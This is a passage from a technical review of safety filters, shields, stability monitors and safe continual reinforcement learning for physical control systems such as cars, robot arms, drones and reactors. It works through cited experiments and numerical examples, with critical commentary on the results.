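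3. It checks whether that state is in $S$.
4. If so, it passes $a^L$ unchanged. Otherwise it sends the closest action that keeps the plant in $S$, or lets a backup controller take over.

The closest action is the solution of

$$\min_a \|a - a^L\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(s,a)+\eta \in S \ \text{ for all } \eta .$$

The backup is a trusted controller that can bring the plant to safety from anywhere in $S$. For the car, full braking is enough.

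None of these steps depends on how the learner arrived at its proposal. As long as the model is right, the plant stays in $S$ even if the learner is still adapting or its network produces nonsense.

Suppose the car approaches an obstacle at $v = 20$ metres per second and the filter checks the learner's proposed action ten times a second. The brakes can slow the car at $b = 8$ metres per second squared, so it needs $v^2/(2b) = 25$ metres to stop. At a distance of 28 metres, the learner proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later the car would be 25.99 metres away and would need 25.50 metres to stop, so the filter passes the action. The learner then proposes the same acceleration again, which would leave the car 23.96 metres away when it needs 26.01 metres to stop. The filter instead brakes at 6.0 metres per second squared, the gentlest braking that still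 leaves room to stop.

### When the road turns slippery

Suppose the car is 30 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 20 metres a second, when the road turns slippery and $b$ drops from 8 to 4. As with the faded brakes earlier, the stopping distance doubles to 50 metres. The car had five metres to spare before the change and is now outside its safe set. No filter can prevent the collision at this point, because even if it detects the change immediately and brakes fully, the car reaches the obstacle at 12.6 metres a second.

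The engineer therefore has to build the set before the changes it must cover happen. A set built for $b = 4$ keeps the car at least 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres a second, or limits it to at most 15.5 metres a second at a distance of 30 metres. If the road then turns slippery, the car can still stop. But if the road might also ice over and leave $b = 1$, the car would have to stay at least 200 metres away at 20 metres a second. Somebody has to decide which changes the set must cover, and the guarantee no longer holds if any other change occurs. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) makes a related point about robots that discover their surroundings as they move. Certifying safety forever would generally require strong assumptions about future conditions, so the method certifies it only over a limited horizon.

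Covering several possible plants is harder when the right action depends on which plant the controller is facing. If the controller detects a change immediately, every state in $S$ needs a safe action for each possible $f$, and these actions can differ. During the transient, before it has detected the change, each state needs a single action that is safe for every possible $f$. This stricter condition may leave a much smaller safe set, or none. Braking in a straight line is an easy case because full braking is the best response on any road.

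Steering through bends is harder, as Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* with a filter meant to keep a car between the edges of a track. The filter receives a value for the tyres' friction coefficient, a measure of their grip. On a level road, decelerations of 8 and 4 metres per second squared correspond to coefficients of about 0.8 and 0.4. In simulation, they combined the filter with a racing controller that they had deliberately tuned badly. Without the filter, the car left the track in every run. The table gives the share of 30 runs in which it left the track despite the filter.

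| True grip | Assumed grip 0.20 too low | Assumed grip correct | Assumed grip 0.20 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 17% | 0% | 73% |
| 0.92 | 40% | 0% | 43% |

Overestimating the grip of a slippery road was the worst mistake, as the braking example suggests. But underestimating grip also caused failures, because commands suited to low grip can take a car with more grip off the track, so assuming the lowest grip is not always safe. The filter tolerated errors of up to about 0.10 in the grip estimate.

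### Reachability with a check on the model

Reachability analysis finds the largest possible safe set by working backwards from the states that break a limit. Most of the computation goes into finding the value function in advance, and the filter then only has to look it up. For Sahin and colleagues' car, which has eight state variables, the usual grid would be far too large.

They trained a neural network instead and made grip one of its inputs, so a new grip value selects a different safe set without retraining. Given the correct value, the filter kept the simulated car on the track at every tested grip from 0.4 to 2.0. A version trained only for a grip of 0.92 failed in every run at 0.4 and 0.6. They also tested the filter on a full-scale car with a professional driver who tried to leave the track. The car's centre of gravity stayed within the track in every session, and accelerations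 approached 1 g.

All the sessions took place on dry pavement, and the assumed grip values that the drivers tried were all within 0.12 of the measured grip, so the tests do not show what happens when grip actually changes. Sahin and colleagues treat the network as uncertified because it only approximates the true value function. The network also assumes that grip stays constant during the 12 seconds it looks ahead. Even with the correct value for a dry road, it can admit states from which the car could not recover if the next bend were wet. The grip value has to come from another component, which could be the model bank of AL-Sunni and colleagues.

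An older supervisor checks its model while it runs. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, estimate the unmodelled forces with a Gaussian process and compute the reachability value $W$, the worst future safety margin, for all forces within the resulting bounds. The controller then follows

$$\pi(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_L(s) & \text{if } W(s) > 0, \\ \pi^*(s) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

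where $\pi_L$ is the learner's policy and $\pi^*$ the safest one. As data accumulate, the bounds usually tighten and the safe set grows.

The usual proof requires those bounds to be right everywhere, but Fisac and colleagues show that, for any level $\alpha \ge 0$, the safe policy can keep the plant among the states with $W \ge \alpha$ even if the bounds are right only where $W = \alpha$. When measurements don't match the model, the supervisor can therefore intervene early and keep the plant in a smaller set, on whose boundary the model still fits.

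In an experiment by Fisac and colleagues, a small drone learned by trial and error to follow a vertical path close to the ground. It never crashed, although the safety analysis treated it as a point mass. The experimenters then switched on a fan, and the drone retreated from the disturbed air. Without the check on the model, the same disturbance could drive it into the ground. The theory assumes that the unmodelled force is a fixed function of the state. Switching on a fan in mid-flight violates that assumption, so the drone's safety depended on detecting the mismatch in time. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the reachability analysis and the Gaussian process scale poorly to systems with many state variables.

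*Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) still describes unexpected changes in the dynamics as a weakness of existing filters and argues for adapting the safety function itself in real time.

### Planning a way out

A predictive safety filter does not need a large precomputed safe set. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) presented the approach for nonlinear plants. At each step, the filter searches for a sequence of $T$ actions that starts as close as possible to the learner's proposed action, keeps every predicted state within the limits, and ends in a small terminal set where a simple controller can hold the plant indefinitely. If such a sequence can start with the proposed action itself, the filter passes that action through unchanged.

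In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026), the filter stores the last safe action sequence as a backup. When it has to intervene, it applies the first remaining action and shifts the rest forward by one step. If the model is exact, the stored sequence stays valid until the plant reaches the terminal set.

For the car, the terminal set could consist of all states in which the car is stationary and clear of the obstacle. From 20 metres a second, the car needs 2.5 seconds to stop on the dry road, or 25 steps at ten steps a second, so a horizon of 30 steps is long enough. On the slippery road it needs 50 steps, so a filter with a 30-step horizon finds no valid plan at that speed, even if the obstacle is 200 metres away. The horizon, like the safe set, must therefore allow for possible changes in the plant.

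The controller must solve an optimisation problem at each step while it runs. Schoellig and colleagues explain that this problem is convex, and so can be solved reliably, if the plant is linear and has simple limits, but is generally non-convex if the plant is nonlinear. A variant called model predictive shielding needs less computation because it only simulates a fixed backup policy and checks that it leads to safety, instead of searching for a safe manoeuvre. However, it rejects an action whenever the backup policy would fail afterwards, even if a different manoeuvre would have been safe.

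Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small deviations from the model can leave a predictive filter without a valid plan. They add a second planning problem with soft limits, which always has a solution. They prove that it leads the plant back towards states where the original filter works, and demonstrate this in numerical examples. The method suits limits that a plant can briefly exceed, such as a temperature limit with some margin, but the car 30 metres from the obstacle would still crash.

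### Shields from a discrete model

Where engineers can describe the plant by a list of discrete states and actions, they can use a shield, which checks and overrides commands in the same way. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) built shields for traffic lights that are recomputed as the traffic changes. The state consists of the number of cars waiting on each of four roads and the controller's latest command. To keep the model finite, they treat any queue longer than a cut-off as having the cut-off length.

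During operation, the shield counts how often each transition occurs and multiplies the old counts by a factor below 1 at each update, so recent traffic matters most. In the experiments, it built a new model and a new shield every 500 seconds. The computation took 0.06 seconds with a cut-off of 4 cars, which gives a model with 1,250 states, and 15 seconds with a cut-off of 30, which gives about 1.8 million states. An earlier method, which treated the controller as an adversary, needed more than ten minutes at a cut-off of 9.

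In one simulation, traffic lights with fixed timings worked well until one road began to carry 65 per cent of the arriving cars. The shields reduced the total waiting time by orders of magnitude. But they were first recomputed 500 seconds after the traffic changed, and those with a high penalty for interfering needed several more updates before they had much effect. That delay is tolerable when the problem is a traffic jam. The shield also enforces no hard limit, since it minimises a weighted average of the imbalance between the queues and the penalty for interfering. A model 500 seconds out of date would be a more serious problem for shields that block unsafe actions outright.

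### Exploring with a way back

A learner can also enlarge its own safe set. Fisac and colleagues describe an earlier method for plants with uncertain transition probabilities, which lets the learner explore only while it could still return to its starting state with a high enough probability. They admire the analysis but note that the method was demonstrated in toy grid worlds and leaves open how the learner should update its beliefs in practice.

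The car can enlarge its safe set much as the stiffening joint enlarged its region of attraction. If it knows only that $b$ lies between 1 and 8, it may travel at up to 7.7 metres a second at a distance of 30 metres. It then brakes hard from 5 metres a second, which takes at most 12.5 metres even on ice, and learns from the measured deceleration that $b$ is at least 6. This raises its permitted speed at 30 metres to 19 metres a second.

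If the road later turns slippery, the car may already be going too fast, just as relaxing the reactor's temperature limit left it worse prepared for the next catalyst. A change can also remove a way back. For example, a rover might drive down a slope that it can climb with six working wheels, then be unable to get back up after one seizes.

### Stability without limits

Some supervisors judge the learner's controllers instead of its individual actions. In *Stable adaptive control with online learning* (2004), Ng and Kim wanted to make arbitrary learning algorithms acceptable for aircraft. They argued that testing alone would take too long, since convincingly showing that 100 aircraft can each fly safely for 10,000 hours requires a million hours of test flights.

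Their plant is linear, $x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$, and the learner proposes a new gain matrix $\hat K$ at each step. It is not enough to check that each $\hat K$ would be stable if it stayed in place. In their example, either of two controllers makes the state die away on its own, but alternating between them multiplies it by about 100 every two steps. The monitor therefore examines the new closed loop $\hat D = A + B\hat K$ together with the recent ones, $D_{t-1}$, $D_{t-2}$ and so on. It accepts $\hat K$ only if

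$$\sigma_{\max}\big(\hat D^{\,j} D_{t-1} D_{t-2} \cdots D_{t-N+j}\big) \le 1-\varepsilon \qquad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, N,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Every stretch of $N$ steps must then shrink the state, however long the new gains stay in use. Otherwise the monitor keeps the old gains. With $N = 150$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it allowed a switch between the two controllers only about every 140 steps, and the state stayed small.

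Ng and Kim prove that bounded disturbances then produce bounded states, whatever the learner does. The proof assumes that the designer knows $A$ and $B$ and starts with a stable controller, so a change in the plant can invalidate the test. They suggest checking every possible plant in a bounded set, which takes much more computation. "Bounded" is also a weak promise here. The bound in the proof is the size of the disturbance multiplied by

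$$\frac{N(1+\psi)^N}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\psi$ depends on the plant and the largest gains allowed. For $\psi = 1$ and the settings above, this factor is about $2 \times 10^{48}$. The actual states were far smaller, but the theorem would not assure an engineer that an aircraft's bank angle stays below 60 degrees.

*Safe Adaptive Switching Through Infinite Controller Set* (Stefanovic, Paul and Safonov, 2005) also uses "safe" to mean stable. Its method needs no model of the plant and assumes only that at least one candidate controller would stabilise the plant and meet the performance goals. For each candidate, the algorithm calculates the command that would have produced the recorded data if that candidate had been controlling the plant. If the recorded signals are large compared with this command, the algorithm assigns the candidate a high cost. It switches controllers when another candidate's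 cost is lower than the current one's by more than a set margin, and the paper proves a limit on the number of switches.

In one simulation with three candidate controllers, a cost function that gave less weight to old errors led the algorithm to drop the only stabilising controller and settle on a destabilising one. Stefanovic and colleagues then used a cost function that meets the theorem's conditions and deliberately started with a destabilising controller, since the algorithm is sure to replace it eventually. But the replacement may come too late for a plant with limits. If the reactor starts one degree from its set point with $a = 3$ and a gain of zero, it passes the damage limit of $x = 2$ after one minute.

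The theorem also requires a cost that never falls over time. A candidate that did badly on the old plant therefore keeps its high cost after the plant changes, even if it is now the right one. The requirement suits an unknown but constant plant better than one that keeps changing.

### Objections to safety filters

Critics argue that filters act late. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a reachability filter that stays passive while the safety margin is large and takes evasive action near the boundary. In the braking example, the command went from accelerating at 2 to braking at 6 metres per second squared within a tenth of a second. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), small fluctuations near the boundary can also switch a barrier constraint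 on and off repeatedly, which makes the control signal chatter and wears out the actuators. The filter's optimisation may also fail or finish too late, according to the same paper.

A designer can make the filter intervene sooner. Under the barrier condition from the section on certificates, with $\kappa = 0.1$, a car travelling at 20 metres a second has to start slowing 45 metres from the obstacle. A filter that waits until the last moment lets the car keep its speed until it is 27 metres away. In Sahin and colleagues' tests with the professional driver, the filter changed 99 per cent of commands near the boundary and 15 per cent where the margin was largest. A stored backup plan helps when the computation is late. However, 45 metres would still be too close if the grip halved, so earlier intervention does not replace a safe set built for that change.

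A more serious worry for a learning controller is that the filter hides its errors. Ng and Kim's simulated Boeing 747 estimated its sensor noise while flying. Occasionally an update overshot and made the estimated variance negative, an impossible value, and from then on the design software produced gains that made the aircraft ignore its sensors. Without the monitor, the aircraft went into growing oscillations. The monitor kept it stable, but only by repeatedly rejecting the faulty gains. The estimator remained broken, so the aircraft had in effect stopped adapting, which could not be seen from its smooth flight.

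The filter changed 84 per cent of the professional driver's commands and the car never left the track, so one can infer little about whoever proposes the actions from a clean safety record. Recording the filter's interventions remedies this. A learner given both its proposed action and the action sent to the plant can avoid attributing the outcome to the wrong one. The designer can also penalise the learner for each intervention and treat a sudden rise in interventions as a sign that the plant has changed or the learner has failed. Pranger and colleagues penalise interference, but they apply the penalty to the shield, so the controller does not learn from it.

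Filters can also be too cautious. Fisac and colleagues note that wide bounds on the model error shrink the safe set and restrict the learner, but narrow bounds may not contain the real error. The loss in performance depends on how much the possible plants differ. On simulated tracks outside its training data, Sahin and colleagues' filter lowered the car's average speed by only 3 per cent when it allowed for a 10 per cent error in grip. If the filter allows for grip that might halve, the car must keep twice the distance, even on dry days.

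## Staying safe through repeated changes

Suppose a car's neural network controller learns to corner on ice one winter and then trains on dry roads all summer. The summer training changes many of the weights the controller used on ice, so by the next winter the car may slide off bends it had learned to take safely, a failure researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Coursey and colleagues criticize adaptive control because its methods typically keep no record of earlier conditions, so they have to relearn a plant they have controlled before. Relearning matters little for L1 control, which responds within a fraction of a second, but a great deal for a learner that needs hours.

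Changes can also arrive faster than the controller adapts. The error left over from one change then adds to the error from the next, so a series of changes can do damage that no single change would have done alone.

### Remembering the limits

Coursey and colleagues define safe continual reinforcement learning as a constrained optimisation problem. On the present task $\tau$, the learner looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

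$$\max_\pi V_\pi^{(\tau)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} V_\pi^{(\kappa)} \ge V_{\pi^*_\kappa}^{(\kappa)} - \epsilon & \text{for every past task } \kappa, \\ C_\pi^{(\kappa)} \le d^{(\kappa)} & \text{for every past task and the present one.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi^*_\kappa$ is the best policy the learner found while training on task $\kappa$, and $C$ is a value function for costs such as speeding or collisions. The constraint on $V$ allows performance on an old task to fall by at most $\epsilon$. The constraint on $C$ keeps the expected cost within a limit $d$, on old tasks as well as the new one.

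This makes safety a soft constraint. If a crash has a cost of 100 and the limit is 1, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred stays within the limit, ignoring discounting. Coursey and colleagues chose soft constraints to study the trade-off between safety and adaptation. They leave hard constraints, which a rocket engine would need, as an open problem.

The problem may also have no solution if the policy cannot tell the tasks apart. In the earlier plant $x_{t+1} = x_t + b u_t$ with the control $u_t = -c x_t$, suppose safety requires the deviation to shrink by at least half at every step. An actuator of strength $b = 1$ then needs a $c$ between 0.5 and 1.5, while one of strength 4 needs a $c$ between 0.125 and 0.375. No single value of $c$ suits both, so the controller has to recognise which actuator it has.

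### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

Coursey and colleagues tested eight learning algorithms on three simulated robots, with five random seeds each. The Half-Cheetah goes through eight periods of a million steps, some with both legs and others with the front or back leg missing. The four-legged ant follows the same schedule but loses both front legs or both back legs. Both the Half-Cheetah and the ant have fixed speed limits. The robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three, with two million steps per task. A coffee mug stands at a random place between the arm and its goal.

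The baseline is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO ignores costs, but three of the other algorithms account for them. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) includes the cost limit in every update, while PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID apply a penalty to cost and raise it when the policy exceeds the limit. Experience replay mixes stored data from earlier tasks into training.

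The remaining three use elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks. The learner minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2 ,$$

where $F_i$ is large if a small change in weight $i$ would noticeably change the robot's actions on the old task. For a single weight, if the new task's loss has curvature $L$ and its lowest point is at $\theta^{\text{new}}$, training settles at

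$$\theta = \frac{L\,\theta^{\text{new}} + \lambda F\,\theta^{\text{old}}}{L + \lambda F} .$$

With $\lambda F = L$, the weight ends up halfway between its old value and the one the new task favours. EWC does not ensure that this compromise is safe on the old task. The penalty also gains a term with every task, so after nine tasks that all favoured the same old value, the weight could move only a tenth of the way towards a new one.

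Coursey and colleagues estimate $F$ from the last episode of each task. If the robot stays far from its limits in that episode, the data contain little information about how it would act near them, so EWC may not protect the weights that matter there.

Two proposed versions of EWC take safety into account. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward. A step on which the cheetah exceeds its limit of 3.2 metres a second has a cost of 1, so the cheetah would have to run faster than 8.2 metres a second to earn more than it could at the limit. CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged but divides each sample's contribution to $F$ by one plus its cost, so that the learner is freer to change the weights behind unsafe behaviour. For the cheetah, this only halves the influence of a speeding step.

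The table gives the results for the cheetah. Forgetting is the drop in reward when a task returns, as a fraction of the reward gained by learning it. Cost is the total cost during training divided by the number of visits to each task, and is given with its standard deviation across seeds and tasks.

| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 |
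| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 ± 110 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 ± 453 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 ± 281 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 ± 1,182 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 ± 3,476 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 ± 452 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 ± 3,417 |

CPO's cost was 93 per cent lower than plain PPO's, but it had lost more than half of what it had learned by the time a task came back. Safe EWC forgot much less and had the lowest average cost, but its costs varied so widely that the difference in average cost between it and CPO could be due to chance.

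Coursey and colleagues conclude that safe methods tend to forget and continual methods tend to be unsafe. The table supports the claim about continual methods better than the claim about safe ones. CPPO-PID has no mechanism for remembering, yet it forgot no more than PPO did. CPO is built on a different algorithm, which may explain some of its forgetting.

The ant and the arm give a more mixed picture. Experience replay is missing because it ran out of memory on both.

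| Method | Ant: reward | Ant: forgetting | Ant: cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
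| Safe EWC | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

On the ant, Safe EWC's cost was less than half that of any other method, and here the difference was much larger than the spread between runs. But Safe EWC forgot slightly more than plain PPO, so better memory probably doesn't explain its low cost. No experiment used the cost penalty without EWC, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

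On the arm, Safe EWC succeeded in only 14 per cent of tasks, against 89 per cent for PPO. With the penalty of five, a mug lying on its side takes 450 points off the reward at every step. An arm that hardly moves avoids that risk and also has little to forget. CPO kept most of PPO's success with about 60 per cent of its safety cost, although for both methods the standard deviation of the cost was larger than the average.

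With every method, violations rose just after a change, even though the limits stayed the same. CPO's cost jumped when the arm first switched from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned. Forgetting the button task cannot explain the first jump, because the arm had never done that task before. The second jump suggests that CPO had forgotten what it learned about avoiding the mug during the button task. Safe EWC showed no such jumps on the arm, but the arm rarely completed its task under that method, so it had fewer chances to hit anything.

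Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The cheetah's results then matched, to every published digit, those of PPO with EWC and no cost penalty. The researchers suggest that the cost term was too weak relative to the other terms in the loss. A likelier explanation is that it had no effect. The cost of a step the robot has already taken is a fixed number, so its derivative with respect to the weights is zero and it cannot influence training.

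EWC has to store the old weights before a new task overwrites them, so it needs to be told when each task begins. The learners had this information in these tests, but slow wear has no such starting point. Coursey and colleagues expect subtle changes to need less adaptation but to be harder to detect.

### Confining the weights

EWC penalizes changes to weights that are important for the old task, but a large enough reward on the new task can outweigh the penalty. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) replaces the penalty with a hard limit. It computes a region of weights in which the policy is provably safe on the old task, and keeps every later update inside that region.

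The engineer first supplies a rule that labels each action in each state as safe or unsafe. An action is unsafe if it could lead to a forbidden state in the next step. The method lists every state that has at least one unsafe action and requires the policy to prefer a safe action in each of those states.

Checking this for a whole region of weights takes a condition that a computer can bound. Suppose that $M$ actions are safe in some state and that the policy gives them a total probability above

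$$\frac{M}{1+M} .$$

At least one safe action must then have a probability above $1/(1+M)$, while the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most likely action is safe. With three safe actions out of four, the threshold is 75 per cent.

The method then looks for the largest box around the old weights, $\theta^{\text{old}} - \alpha \le \theta \le \theta^{\text{old}} + \alpha$, in which the condition holds in every listed state. It checks a box by interval bound propagation, which works out the lowest and highest value each signal in the network could take, layer by layer. During training on the new task, the method moves any weight that leaves the box back to the nearest edge.

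For example, suppose a policy with two weights scores a safe action with $w_1 = 2$ and an unsafe one with $w_2 = 1$, and picks the action with the higher score. A box around these weights with a half-width of 0.49 keeps $w_1$ at 1.51 or more and $w_2$ at 1.49 or less, so the policy always picks the safe action. If a new task pulls the weights towards 1.2 and 1.9, they stop at 1.51 and 1.49. The box also excludes $w_1 = 5$ and $w_2 = 4$, which would be just as safe. In deeper networks, more safe weights are excluded because the interval bounds become looser with every layer.

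Anisimov and colleagues tested the method with ten random seeds on Frozen Lake, a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. The agent learned one map, then trained on another with the holes in different places. All methods reached the goal on the new map in every test.

| Method | Safe runs on the old map | Reached the goal on the old map |
|---|---|---|
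| PPO without protection | 10% | 0% |
| EWC | 60% | 30% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 90% |

On larger maps, up to eight squares by eight, SafeAdapt remained completely safe on the old map but did slightly worse on the new one. In a second game, where the agent had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, the policies from PPO and EWC chose an unsafe action in about 7 per cent of the critical states. Their test runs on the old task happened not to pass through those states, so counting violations would not have revealed the forgetting.

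The certificate covers only the old task, so the agent can fall into any of the new holes while it learns the new map. Similarly, a damaged robot's policy would still be safe if somebody repaired the robot, but nothing certifies how it behaves with the damage. The method therefore does not protect the robot while it adapts.

Even on the old task, the guarantee applies only when the agent always takes its most likely action, whereas PPO picks actions partly at random while it learns. The guarantee also requires a finite set of states, so it doesn't cover the robots in the previous tests unless someone divides their states into a grid. The car one metre from the wall needs labels that rule out the actions that brought it there, because a label based only on the next step would come too late.

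Anisimov and colleagues acknowledge that the box may not contain a good policy for the new task either. They tested one change at a time. To keep every certificate over a longer series of changes, the weights would have to stay in all the boxes at once, and each added box can only reduce the range of weights left for learning.

Projecting a lifelong learner's parameters onto a safe set is an older idea. In *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret* (Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton, 2015), each task $t$ has a vector of policy parameters $\alpha_t = L s_t$, where the matrix $L$ holds knowledge shared by all tasks and $s_t$ selects the parts that task $t$ needs. Each task also has its own safety constraints, $A_t \alpha_t \le b_t$. The learner first updates $L$ and $s_t$ as if there were no constraints, then moves them to the closest values that satisfy the constraints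 of every task so far.

Some limits fit this form easily. If a controller applies the torque $u = -cx$ to a joint that swings up to 1.5 radians, and the motor can deliver at most 3 units of torque, the constraint is $c \le 2$ whatever the joint's friction. A limit on how far the joint overshoots is harder to express this way, because overshoot depends on the dynamics. After a change, the designer would have to know the new dynamics to write the right constraint.

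Bou Ammar and colleagues prove that the regret over $R$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt{R}$, even if an adversary chooses the order of the tasks. They report that earlier lifelong methods had regret proportional to $R$. The new bound on average regret per round shrinks towards zero, falling by a factor of ten each time the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. It still allows heavy losses in the first rounds after a new task appears.

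### Learning on a real arm

Most of this work remains in simulation, but *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that continued to train on a real seven-joint KUKA industrial arm. The policy was first trained in simulation, with joint stiffness and damping varied between 10 and 1,000 and noise added to the measurements. On the real arm, a safe learning method then adjusted the policy while EWC kept it close to the one from the simulator.

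That method chooses between reward and safety according to the current cost. If the cost is well above its limit, an update reduces only the cost, and if it is well below, an update increases only the reward. In between, it combines the two gradients, $g_r$ for reward and $g_c$ for safety. When they point in conflicting directions, it replaces the reward gradient with

$$g_r - \frac{g_r \cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}\, g_c ,$$

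which keeps only the part of the reward improvement that does not raise the cost, at least for a small step. It corrects the safety gradient in the same way and takes a weighted average of the two.

In one task, the arm used two of its joints to reach four targets, training on each in turn. It had to stay within preset joint limits and stopped whenever it reached a limit. Josifovski and colleagues compared four ways of continuing to learn: using the safety objective, EWC, both, or neither.

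The versions that pursued only reward learned to move faster, overshot the targets and ran into the joint limits. EWC did not prevent this, and PPO with EWC also had high costs in Coursey and colleagues' tests. The version with the safety objective alone adapted quickly to each target but became worse at the others. Only the version with both EWC and the safety objective improved on the original policy across all four targets. It adapted more slowly, and some of its safety came from approaching targets at lower speed or staying away from those near a joint limit.

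The arm also had to grasp a box. In tests on the real arm, the success rate rose from 20 per cent before adaptation to 60 per cent afterwards, and the average penalty from collisions and joint limits fell to zero. These figures cover five random seeds. If each seed contributed one grasp, success rose from one in five to three in five, which is encouraging but weak evidence.

During the tests, the arm had to cope with new targets and with the difference between the simulator and the real machine, but it did not wear or break. Josifovski and colleagues assume that any later change stays within the ranges they simulated, and their method cannot yet detect a change outside those ranges.

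The arm took up to 100 attempts of ten seconds each, or about 17 minutes, to adapt to one target. That is fast enough for a target that changes once a day, but too slow for one that changes every ten minutes.

### When changes outpace adaptation

The reactor example shows how quickly a controller must adapt to keep up with a change. Suppose the controller keeps the gain 1 above its current estimate of $a$, and the estimate approaches the true value with a time constant of five minutes. If $a$ rises steadily at a rate $v$, the estimate eventually lags by $5v$. The temperature stays under control while the lag is below 1, so the controller can follow a rise of up to 0.2 a minute. At 0.3 a minute, $a$ overtakes the gain after five and a half minutes and the temperature deviation starts to grow.

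Sudden changes can accumulate in the same way. If $a$ jumps by 0.6 every three minutes, the first jump is harmless because it uses up only 0.6 of the margin. By the second jump, the estimate has closed less than half of the gap, so the lag rises to 0.93. After the third jump it is 1.11, and the temperature begins to run away. Testing the controller on single jumps would not have revealed this.

If the controller could foresee such a series, it could raise its margin in advance. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, builds a learner called LILAC+ on this idea. It describes the current conditions by a context $\kappa_t$, forecasts the context $H$ steps ahead, and computes

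$$\rho_t = \frac{v^{\text{req}}_t}{v^{\text{cap}}_t}, \qquad v^{\text{req}}_t = \frac{\text{distance between } \hat\kappa_{t+H} \text{ and } \hat\kappa_t}{H} .$$

The required speed $v^{\text{req}}$ is how fast the context is expected to change. The available speed $v^{\text{cap}}$ is the largest recent change from which the system returned to permitted actions without an emergency fallback. If the ratio $\rho_t = v^{\text{req}}/v^{\text{cap}}$ exceeds 1, the learner restricts its behaviour before the change arrives. For the reactor with $a$ rising at 0.3 a minute, the ratio would be 1.5.

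LILAC+ also adjusts its limits to the conditions it expects and spreads its allowed violations over time. If the remaining budget allows a total cost of 10 over the next 100 steps, it permits at most 0.1 per step, and less when it forecasts risky conditions or the ratio is above 1.

Tomashevskiy tested it on a simulated car merging onto a motorway while traffic density, driver aggressiveness and sensor noise changed. When the ratio exceeded 1, the car had to leave larger gaps and more time to a possible collision. The figures are averages over 30 runs.

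| Controller | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.5 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.7 |

Ordinary fixed constraints achieved 98 per cent of the total reduction in violations. LILAC+ removed two thirds of the remaining violations but lost a further 8 per cent of the reward. The test conditions were favourable because its detector read the traffic settings directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer them from its sensors, which would take time and lead to mistakes.

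*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tests the comparison of speeds by itself. One neural network infers the context from recent driving, and another forecasts it ten updates ahead. The available speed again comes from changes after which violations fell back to a tolerable rate in time. When the ratio exceeds 1, a shield blocks actions whose predicted risk is above a lowered threshold, and a penalty in the reward trains the policy to avoid them.

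The table shows the violation rate in the first 1,000 steps after a change and between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after it. The peak is the highest rate in any 1,000 consecutive steps.

| Method | First 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither response | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.084 |
| Reward penalty only | 0.056 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| Shield only | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.034 |
| Both | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.054 |

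With both responses, the early rate fell by about a third, and the shield alone did better on the other two measures. But these results are weak evidence about the transient, because the traffic had an even chance of changing at every step. Each regime therefore lasted two steps on average, and the "first 1,000 steps" after one change contained about 500 others. This explains why the early and late rates are nearly equal without either response. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the windows can contain further changes. Even in the calmest setting tested, with a 1 per cent chance of change per step, each early window would contain about ten changes.

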